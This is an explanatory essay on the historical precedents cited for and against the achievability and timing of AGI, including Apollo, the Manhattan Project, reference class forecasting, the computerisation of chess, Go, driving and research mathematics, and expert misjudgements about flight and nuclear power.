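# Historical precedents used to argue that machine intelligence is achievable

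## What it means to argue from precedent

People have disagreed for decades about whether and when anyone will achieve machine intelligence, meaning machines that do what human intelligence does. Much of the disagreement is about history. In this debate, a precedent is a past achievement or failure cited as evidence about whether, when or how machine intelligence will come. Those who expect it point to computers that took over arithmetic and chess, to aeroplanes and nuclear energy, which arrived soon after experts had doubted them, and to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Sceptics point to confident forecasts that failed and expensive programmes that fell short of their aims.

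In everyday use, people often argue that the United States landed people on the Moon eight years after it decided to, so a country that wanted machine intelligence badly enough could have it in about as long. This argument uses a past case, the Apollo programme, which first landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, to support a claim about AI. It depends mostly on the usually unstated assumption that building machine intelligence is the same sort of problem as reaching the Moon, hard but solvable with money and engineering. Both undertakings are ambitious and costly, but so were many projects that failed, so the argument requires the two to be alike in whatever made Apollo work.

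Published arguments from precedent use the outcomes of past projects to predict what will happen with AI. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, name the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO and the Large Hadron Collider as the most comparable precedents. Large-scale engineering brought all five to completion, and Levin and Maas see no compelling reason in advance to expect anything different of AI. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, uses the atomic bomb as its precedent. Early warnings of a bomb were dismissed, many sceptical scientists changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the government then started the Manhattan Project. The chapter predicts the same sequence for AI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme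 modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that Apollo was a better model because it drew on the whole of society.

The target in all of these arguments is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Levin and Maas require at least human level in every cognitive domain, while *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) adds that the system must do the work for no more money than a human would cost. This condition matters when the precedent is an expensive achievement like Apollo. A system that matched people at a thousand times their wages would meet Levin and Maas's definition but fail Davidson's.

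### Possible, soon, or sooner with money

People draw three different conclusions from precedents, and they often shift from one to another within a paragraph. The first is that nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what human intelligence does. The second is that machine intelligence will arrive within a given number of years. The third is that money and organisation can speed up its arrival, so a large programme (a centrally funded technical effort with a stated goal) would achieve it sooner than scattered research.

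Proof that something is possible does not establish when it will happen. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had derived the fundamental laws of rocketry by 1898, seventy-one years before the Moon landing. Nor does an early date imply that money would help. Levin and Maas describe a scenario in which a single theoretical discovery, which costs almost nothing to put into practice, turns existing hardware and software into AGI. That discovery might come next year or in fifty years, and a large programme would do little to speed it up. Some forecasters explicitly separate possibility from timing. Davidson's central estimate, for example, assigns 10 percent of its initial weight to the chance that AGI is impossible.

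Apollo is strong evidence that a technical project can be accelerated, but hardly any evidence that an unproven goal is achievable, because engineers had largely established that a Moon landing was possible before President Kennedy proposed it to Congress in May 1961. In 1948, H. E. Ross read a paper to the British Interplanetary Society on the technical requirements of a manned lunar landing. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) record that George Low, who ran human spaceflight at the agency's headquarters, recommended a landing as the long-range objective. In February 1961, a NASA working group under Low reported that safe lunar flight needed "no invention or breakthrough" to be feasible. According to Logsdon, the agency could tell Kennedy that a landing was technologically feasible by 1967, given approval and enough funding.

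Low's group still did not know how much radiation shielding a crew would need or how people would tolerate long weightlessness, since the longest manned weightless flight it could cite had lasted one minute. According to a later NASA history, the agency was not sure in May 1961 how it would carry out the mission at all. But these were gaps in engineering and physiology, and the planners could say in advance which tests would close them. Apollo does not answer someone who doubts that a machine can think, or who believes that nobody yet understands what intelligence is, because its planners never faced that kind of doubt. To argue that machine intelligence is possible, people turn to other precedents, or to the human brain as a physical system that is already intelligent.

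The landing alone does not show even that Kennedy's push accelerated the program. That depends partly on when a landing would have happened without the push, under a schedule that was never carried out. The February 1961 plan, which predates Kennedy's decision, assumed about $700 million a year for ten years and put the first landing between 1968 and 1971, perhaps earlier with more money at the start and "some calculated risks". Measured against those dates, Kennedy's push gained two years at most. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) instead describes a stepped strategy that would have taken NASA generations, and compared with that the gain looks very large. The February dates may also have been too optimistic. In 1958 Air Force planners had proposed a landing by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion, and Logsdon judges that the military plans in general underestimated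 both time and cost.

The basic science must also be mature enough to guide spending. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working atomic bomb by 1935, because the science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on.

### Analogy and reference class forecasting

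The arguments so far are analogies, which draw conclusions about AI from one or a few past cases that loosely resemble it. Reference class forecasting instead relies on counting. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to guide a forecast, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. For example, Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that passenger forecasts were off by more than 20 percent in 84 percent of rail projects. Someone planning a new line can take 84 percent as the starting chance of an error that large, before considering anything particular to the line.

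The method began with *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. The report distinguishes case data about the thing being forecast, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from base-rate data about the outcomes of similar things, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on case data even when it is thin and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky thought this neglect of base rates was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. It explains why plans run late. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and a planner who considers the project piece by piece tends to miss this. Asking how long such projects usually take avoids the problem, because past completion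 times already include the mishaps.

Kahneman had learned this from experience. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, he recalled writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group at the Hebrew University. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the group would take to hand in a finished book, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than about seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The group carried on anyway. By Flyvbjerg's account, it finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the book.

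Flyvbjerg sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on enough projects.
3. Place the present project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For the textbook project, the reference class was earlier curriculum teams. Forty percent of those teams abandoned their projects, and most of the rest took between seven and ten years to finish. The textbook team ranked a little below the middle of the class.

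Kahneman and Tversky's original version has five steps, because it keeps the expert's intuition and corrects it. After choosing a class and estimating its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

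Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. That hit rate gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no relation to sales, ρ would be zero and the best forecast for every manuscript would be 4,000.

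This method is hard to apply to AGI. Kahneman and Tversky regarded some questions as essentially unique, with little or no base-rate data, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. The arrival of AGI looks more like that than like the sales of a novel. Flyvbjerg also accepts that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. One remedy Kahneman and Tversky suggest is to compare a different quantity. The costs of two development projects in different fields may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they overran can be. Forecasters of AGI have instead widened the class. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* mentions ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures as classes in use, and Davidson uses such classes to estimate the probability of AGI by a given year. Kahneman's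 advice in the interview was to try more than one class and think harder if they disagree, as the classes for AGI do.

The method's forecasts stay close to what has happened before, so it will seldom predict an unprecedented event, and AGI might be one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation. They answered that a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones exceptional.

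Both analogies and counted samples are open to selection bias, the distortion that arises when cases enter a sample because of how they turned out. In the textbook story, the curriculum expert remembered the teams that had given up. If he had counted only published curricula, he would have found a completion rate of 100 percent, because the abandoned projects never produced one. An argument for AGI from the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing has this bias, since it draws only on projects that succeeded.

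### Which precedents go with which conclusion

Five kinds of precedent recur in the debate. Computerisation, the transfer to computers of a task that people used to do, is mostly used to argue that machine intelligence is possible, as are inventions that experts had doubted. Analogies are common in these arguments because a single success can be enough to show possibility. Counted samples of comparable efforts are used to support claims about timing, which depend on some idea of how often and how quickly such efforts succeed.

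Sceptics use past failures mainly to dispute claims about timing and acceleration. One failed programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993. Levin and Maas regard its goal as AGI in all but name.

| Kind of precedent | Examples | Conclusion people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised tasks | Arithmetic, chess | Machine intelligence is possible in principle |
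| Doubted inventions | Powered flight, nuclear energy | It is possible, and may come sooner than experts expect |
| Large programmes | Manhattan Project, Apollo | Money and organisation can bring it forward |
| Counted samples | Ambitious technologies, mathematical conjectures | It has a certain probability of coming within a given time |
| Failures | Missed AI forecasts, Strategic Computing Initiative | It will take longer than enthusiasts expect, and money may not bring it forward |

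## Tasks that computers took over, from arithmetic to research mathematics

The argument from computerised tasks is inductive. Machines took over arithmetic, then proofs in logic, then chess and Go, and each time some informed people had thought the task needed a human mind. Proponents infer that machines will probably also take over the tasks people now consider out of reach. One success would show very little, since a single task might need less thought than people supposed. The argument's strength depends on the number and variety of the tasks, and on how often people have had to revise their views about what machines cannot do.

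Economists who study technology and work commonly divide jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine could do. Daniel Susskind, himself an economist, argues that this approach has often underestimated machines. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane judged that computers could not readily take over driving, legal writing or medical diagnosis. A type of driverless car appeared two years later. Most major law firms have since adopted systems that draft documents, and engineers have built various tools that diagnose health problems. Susskind chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. They do show that careful people who were not hostile to computers still underestimated what computers could do.

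### Calculation, proof and games

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who worked through long calculations with pencil, paper and a desk calculator. People had long seen skill with numbers as a mark of intelligence. Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the 1640s, wrote that its effects came closer to thought than anything animals do. Three centuries later the American electronic computer ENIAC could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about 30 seconds, a task that took a person with a desk calculator about twenty hours.

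Calculation is nonetheless the weakest case in the series, because people had already reduced the work to written rules before machines took it over. Alan Turing wrote in 1950, in a passage that Frey quotes in *The Future of Work*, that a human computer follows fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

Nobody had rules of that kind for finding a proof. The possible chains of inference multiply so fast that a machine trying them all would never finish, so proof seemed to require insight. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw avoided this exhaustive search with a program called the Logic Theorist. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it, and used rules of thumb to choose which lines to pursue. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia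 Mathematica*, one of them more elegantly than the book had.

Chess took much longer. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess. It looked many moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming Kasparov also played his best. Engineers and grandmasters had built the scoring formula by hand from thousands of features, such as king safety.

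That approach did not work for Go. A typical Go position allows about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody could write a good scoring formula either, because strong players judge a Go position largely by its look. A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

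AlphaGo learned from examples how to judge moves and positions. One neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. The program still searched ahead, but only along lines that the networks rated as promising. In an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

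This change of method matters more to the induction than AlphaGo's victory does. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1961 talk by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon said that computers did long numerical calculations easily but found pattern recognition, judgement and insight "unusually difficult and cumbersome". He thought machines that were good at such things might need a different organisation, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job of its own. Neural networks are organised this way, although AlphaGo's ran as software on digital chips. By 2016, computers were succeeding at the kind of task Shannon had called difficult, with roughly the kind of design he had suggested.

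### Driving

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would not take over. They wrote that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce a driver's behavior. They assumed that computers need explicit rules, so people would keep doing the tasks whose rules nobody can state.

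The judgement became famous because it seemed to fail so quickly. Frey and Osborne pointed out in *The future of employment* (2017, first circulated in 2013) that only six years after the judgement, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* pair the left-turn passage with the licence that Nevada issued to a self-driving Google car in 2012. Frey and Osborne took the reversal to show that computerisation was no longer confined to routine work, because a machine with enough data could learn a task that nobody knew how to spell out. They therefore asked which obstacles to computerisation remained, rather than which tasks were routine, and estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at high risk.

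Computers had still not taken over driving when Nevada issued its licence, however. The car that Susskind dates to 2005 crossed a desert course without oncoming traffic. Google's Priuses had a person at the wheel, and Nevada's licence covered tests with people on board. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. Levy and Murnane's judgement held for one, six or sixteen years, depending on whether the desert course, the Priuses or the Waymo service is taken to have disproved it.

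They were also partly right, because nobody discovered a set of rules that captures what drivers do. Engineers did without a complete set of rules by combining laser scanners, detailed maps and software that had learned from recorded driving. Driving therefore supports the claim that computers may be able to do a task even when nobody can explain how people do it. The example is much less encouraging about timing, because ten years passed between Google's announcement and the first public driverless service.

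### Research mathematics

The most recent example is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several more years. In 2025 Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent weeks on a small piece of research and compressed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

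The first scores were very low. QbitAI reports a best result of about 5 percent at launch in July 2025, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports 6.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists xAI's Grok 4 at 2 percent that month, in a run where connection failures affected 8 of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems in a test described in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, and the scores kept rising.

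| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2% | Original | Epoch AI |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original | Wolf |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected | QbitAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected | QbitAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected | QbitAI |

The upper and lower rows come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Of the remaining 43, 41 are private and count towards the score. Models can lose points they deserved on faulty problems, so the correction raised some scores, but it cannot explain most of the rise. By the launch, AI had solved only three problems across all models and attempts. A single model that solved those three and all 12 repaired problems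 would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37 percent. Astra scored 40 out of 41, or 97.6 percent.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it funded FrontierMath, has access to part of it, and published the 97.6 percent figure. As a check, Epoch withholds some problems from the company. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on the original set, with 25 percent on the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent on those it could not. An unfair advantage would have made the score higher on the problems OpenAI could see.

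Some earlier solutions were less impressive than the scores suggested. One by GPT-5.4 Pro apparently used a 2011 preprint as a shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to resist every model, said past attempts had used similar numerical shortcuts, but he found Astra's successful solution close to his own. After Astra solved the problem, according to QbitAI, Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

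Every problem in these four FrontierMath tiers has an answer that its author already knows, but AI has also produced results on the unsolved problems that researchers work on. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In August the company published solutions to ten further problems, found by an early version of Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

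The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result matters, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time.

Announcements of this kind can't be used to work out a success rate because, as Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure one in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 open conjectures in advance, choosing only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

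Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. Repeated attempts and larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. For one of the five, Astra found a counterexample to a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the ability as both new and limited, which seems fair. They add that finding the right question, which their benchmark does not test, is often the harder part of research.

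Mathematicians have started to use these systems in their ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, but only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Whether one success leads to the next

The induction would be much stronger if success at one task brought success at others. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected this of chess. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that these researchers believed a few underlying principles governed all intelligent behaviour, so anyone who understood great chess play would understand "the core of human intellectual behavior" and could apply the same principles elsewhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the researchers should have noticed that some brilliant chess players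 are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play chess badly.

Contrary to expectations, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov produced no methods that could be applied elsewhere. Its search needed exact rules, a fully visible board, a short list of legal moves, and a scoring formula that experts could write down. Medicine and law offer none of these, and even Go lacked such a formula. Kasparov examined a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue did, so the victory also revealed little about how people play, but it showed that a machine can play chess extremely well without most of the abilities that make people intelligent.

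The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned of something like this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He observed that AI programs tended to do well at first on simple problems and then stall, and he denied that the early results were steps towards intelligence. In a later paper he borrowed a comparison from his brother Stuart, in which a monkey that climbs a tree gets higher but makes no progress towards landing on the Moon. Treating early success of this kind as progress towards the final goal is known as the first-step fallacy. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser also quotes, traced the usual disappointment to combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities to check grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a small example becomes impractical on a real one.

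Dreyfus argued that a good chess player first notices which part of the board matters and only then counts out moves, while a program can only count. Deep Blue won by counting, which showed that counting could be enough for chess but left Dreyfus's distinction intact. AlphaGo is harder to reconcile with his argument because its networks narrowed the search to a few promising moves before the program looked ahead, which is at least a working substitute for noticing what matters.

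Dreyfus was right that, whatever the method, progress on one measure need not continue to the goal. But this doesn't settle whether any particular research programme can reach the goal. Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus was largely correct about the programs of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also notes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. The claim was true with that qualification, which critics who repeat the broad version today leave out.

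### Perception and movement

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out a different weakness. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, and people do both so well that they do not notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

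If computers took over arithmetic, logic and chess first because those tasks suit computers, the induction is weaker, because the series began with the easy cases and the remaining ones should take longer than the early ones did. Simon saw part of this in 1960. He forecast that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, but in the same text he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. Half a century later, ENR reports, Frey and Osborne similarly rated jobs as safe if the work took place in cluttered environments or called for creative or social skill.

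Moravec himself expected computers to match every human ability eventually. He later compared these abilities to a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination near the peaks. His paradox concerns the order in which computers master tasks, and perhaps the delay between them. It gives no reason to think that any task will remain beyond them.

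### One model for many tasks

The best reply to Dreyfus is that a single system can now succeed at many different tasks. Deep Blue could not play draughts. In 2017 AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separately trained network for each. The system that disproved Erdős's conjecture in 2026 is a general model that people also use to write software and do office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results for this model in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

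That is a company's description of its own product, but independent tests also show this breadth. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, with separate versions for mathematics and for software engineering. Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, at 167. Astra is somewhat better at mathematics than at programming, but it is still far broader than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. When one design improves at many unrelated tasks, it becomes hard to argue that each success is an isolated trick. Driving is the main exception in this series, since Waymo's cars run on software built for that purpose.

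Reliability over long tasks is a more serious difficulty. The Erdős trials give some direct evidence on it, because a single attempt could last more than a day. When Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the attempts, Astra disproved one conjecture six times out of six, but it succeeded on the 1931 conjecture in only two attempts out of four, and on two others in one out of three. A human mathematician might not solve any of these problems in a lifetime, so the failures do not reflect badly on Astra. How the user finds out about them matters more. In Lean, the checker rejects a failed proof, so the user loses only the money spent on the attempt.

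Most work has no such checker. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. Astra's rate was 51 percent, a large improvement within one generation from GPT-5.6 Sol's 92 percent. A person who gave Astra a week of legal research would still have to find those errors. Astra also fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks carried out on a computer, where OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 percent.

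The recent successes include almost no physical work, and everything in OpenAI's list happens on a screen. Driverless taxis show that machines can perceive and move in a busy street, but a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and driving well is largely a matter of not touching anything. Plumbers and nurses have to do far more with their hands, and neither a mathematics score nor a driverless taxi is much evidence that machines could do the same. AGI, as defined earlier, covers cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to change a pipe. But if machine intelligence means everything people do with their intelligence, including with their hands, the induction rests on very few cases.

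Dreyfus's objection therefore still applies, but to fewer tasks than in 1965. In calculation, logic, chess, Go and the mathematics benchmarks, a machine can check easily and exactly whether it has succeeded, which is not true of most human work. That lets developers train a system on millions of graded attempts and lets users discard the failures. Driving had no such exact test, and it also had the longest gap between a convincing demonstration and unsupervised use. Anyone who extends the series to managing a company or choosing a research question has to assume that skill learned where answers can be checked will carry over to work where they cannot. The breadth of current models makes that assumption more plausible than it was for Deep Blue, but more proofs and game scores cannot establish it.

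## Flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Some AI researchers doubt that machines will soon do work that no program can check. People who expect machine intelligence often reply that experts have doubted other inventions shortly before someone built them, usually citing either powered flight or nuclear power. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew in December 1903. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", but a nuclear reactor was running by the end of 1942.

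The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the Rutherford story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a short notice of the book, he concludes that sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable, so it is unsafe to assume that general AI is impossible or very far off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell criticises a report in which AI researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible. He objects that the report gave no evidence, and asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. His argument requires only that the chance of machine intelligence be too large to ignore.

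Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses both stories to explain why experts misjudge timing. He argues that people who call an invention decades away usually mean that they can't see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years off or two. They also judge its difficulty by their current tools. And because progress depends on the best-informed people in a field, everyone else tends to think the goal is further away than it is. Yudkowsky points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, so he does not treat doubt as a sign that an invention is near.

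*Book Review* (2020), a Slate Star Codex blog post on *Human Compatible*, opens half in jest with a stronger claim, Clarke's First Law. According to this law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. If that were true, expert doubt would be a reason to expect success.

### Doubters who built the thing they doubted

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright made his forecast privately, to his brother. Yudkowsky pairs it with one by Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi ran the first reactor three years later. The people about to produce these inventions should have been the best placed to foresee them.

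But neither man's doubts stopped him. Fermi spent much of 1939 studying chain reactions in uranium, and his 90 percent doubt left a one in ten chance of success. Someone who gives ten separate projects that chance should expect about one to succeed, so a single success does not show that the estimate was unreasonable.

Long estimates can also be correct on average and still look foolish just before the event. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected number of remaining rolls is always twenty, even just before the successful roll. If an invention depends on an insight that could come at any time, a well-informed person may keep giving the same long estimate until somebody has it. The Wright story is therefore good evidence that a long forecast does not rule out early success, but it does not show that Wilbur reasoned badly.

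### What Rutherford said and what Szilard did

Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. He is usually quoted as saying that anyone who expects a source of power from the transformation of atoms is talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more careful version, in which he was speaking of what could be done "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The press soon dropped this qualification. Two days after the speech, New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine.

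The method available to Rutherford was very inefficient. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, used an accelerator to fire protons at lithium. Only about one proton in a hundred million split a lithium nucleus, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable as a comment on this method.

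The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard found a way round the problem in principle. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. Without losses, eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10²⁴. The energy spent on projectiles had made Cockcroft and Walton's method impractical, but here the experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron.

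Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, follows the historian Richard Rhodes in dating this idea to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech, as Szilard crossed a London street. Russell infers that the gap between an authoritative statement of impossibility and the breakthrough may sometimes be only hours. Badash and colleagues instead write that Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles and had no realistic chance of working. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. In their account, he thought of using neutrons only after this rejection, on a walk in London. They do not date the walk, but Szilard is unlikely to have visited Cambridge and had a proposal rejected within a day of the speech.

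Even by Russell's dating, Szilard had only the idea of a chain reaction within hours, and he knew of no element that could sustain one.

| Date | Event | Time since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1934 | Szilard files his first British patent application | About half a year |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find evidence in Berlin that uranium splits | 5 years |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team starts the first reactor in Chicago | 9 years |
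| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 12 years |
| 1951 | A reactor first generates electricity | 18 years |

Szilard thought beryllium might sustain the reaction, and later hoped indium would, but neither worked. He had assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in the last days of 1938 he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw it. Hahn and Strassmann had just found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. They were trying to identify radioactive products and had no interest in power. The discovery surprised Szilard, the idea's strongest believer, as much as it surprised the sceptics. When he learned of it a month later, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

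This history supports Russell's claim that breakthroughs are hard to predict, but gives much less support to the idea that they come within hours of experts doubting them. Nine years passed between the speech and a working reactor. Progress in the last few years was as fast as it was partly because of the Manhattan Project, which nobody could have foreseen in 1933.

### Whether Rutherford meant it

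Historians disagree about how far the speech expressed Rutherford's real opinion. In a paper quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, and that he publicly dismissed the prospect to disguise and postpone a terrible new weapon. Rutherford had voiced such fears in 1916, when he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace.

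Badash and colleagues attribute Rutherford's remark mainly to irritation with wild speculation in the newspapers. They also find that he hedged. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to judge how serious he was. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them cheaply in quantity.

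That lecture is hard to reconcile with Jenkin's theory, because Rutherford would not have described the neutron route to an audience if he were trying to hide it. More likely, he thought the known methods were hopeless, which they were, and was unsure about others. If so, the usual story misrepresents a correct statement about one technique as a false one about all future techniques. If Jenkin is right, the story is an even weaker example of expert error, because Rutherford did not believe what he said.

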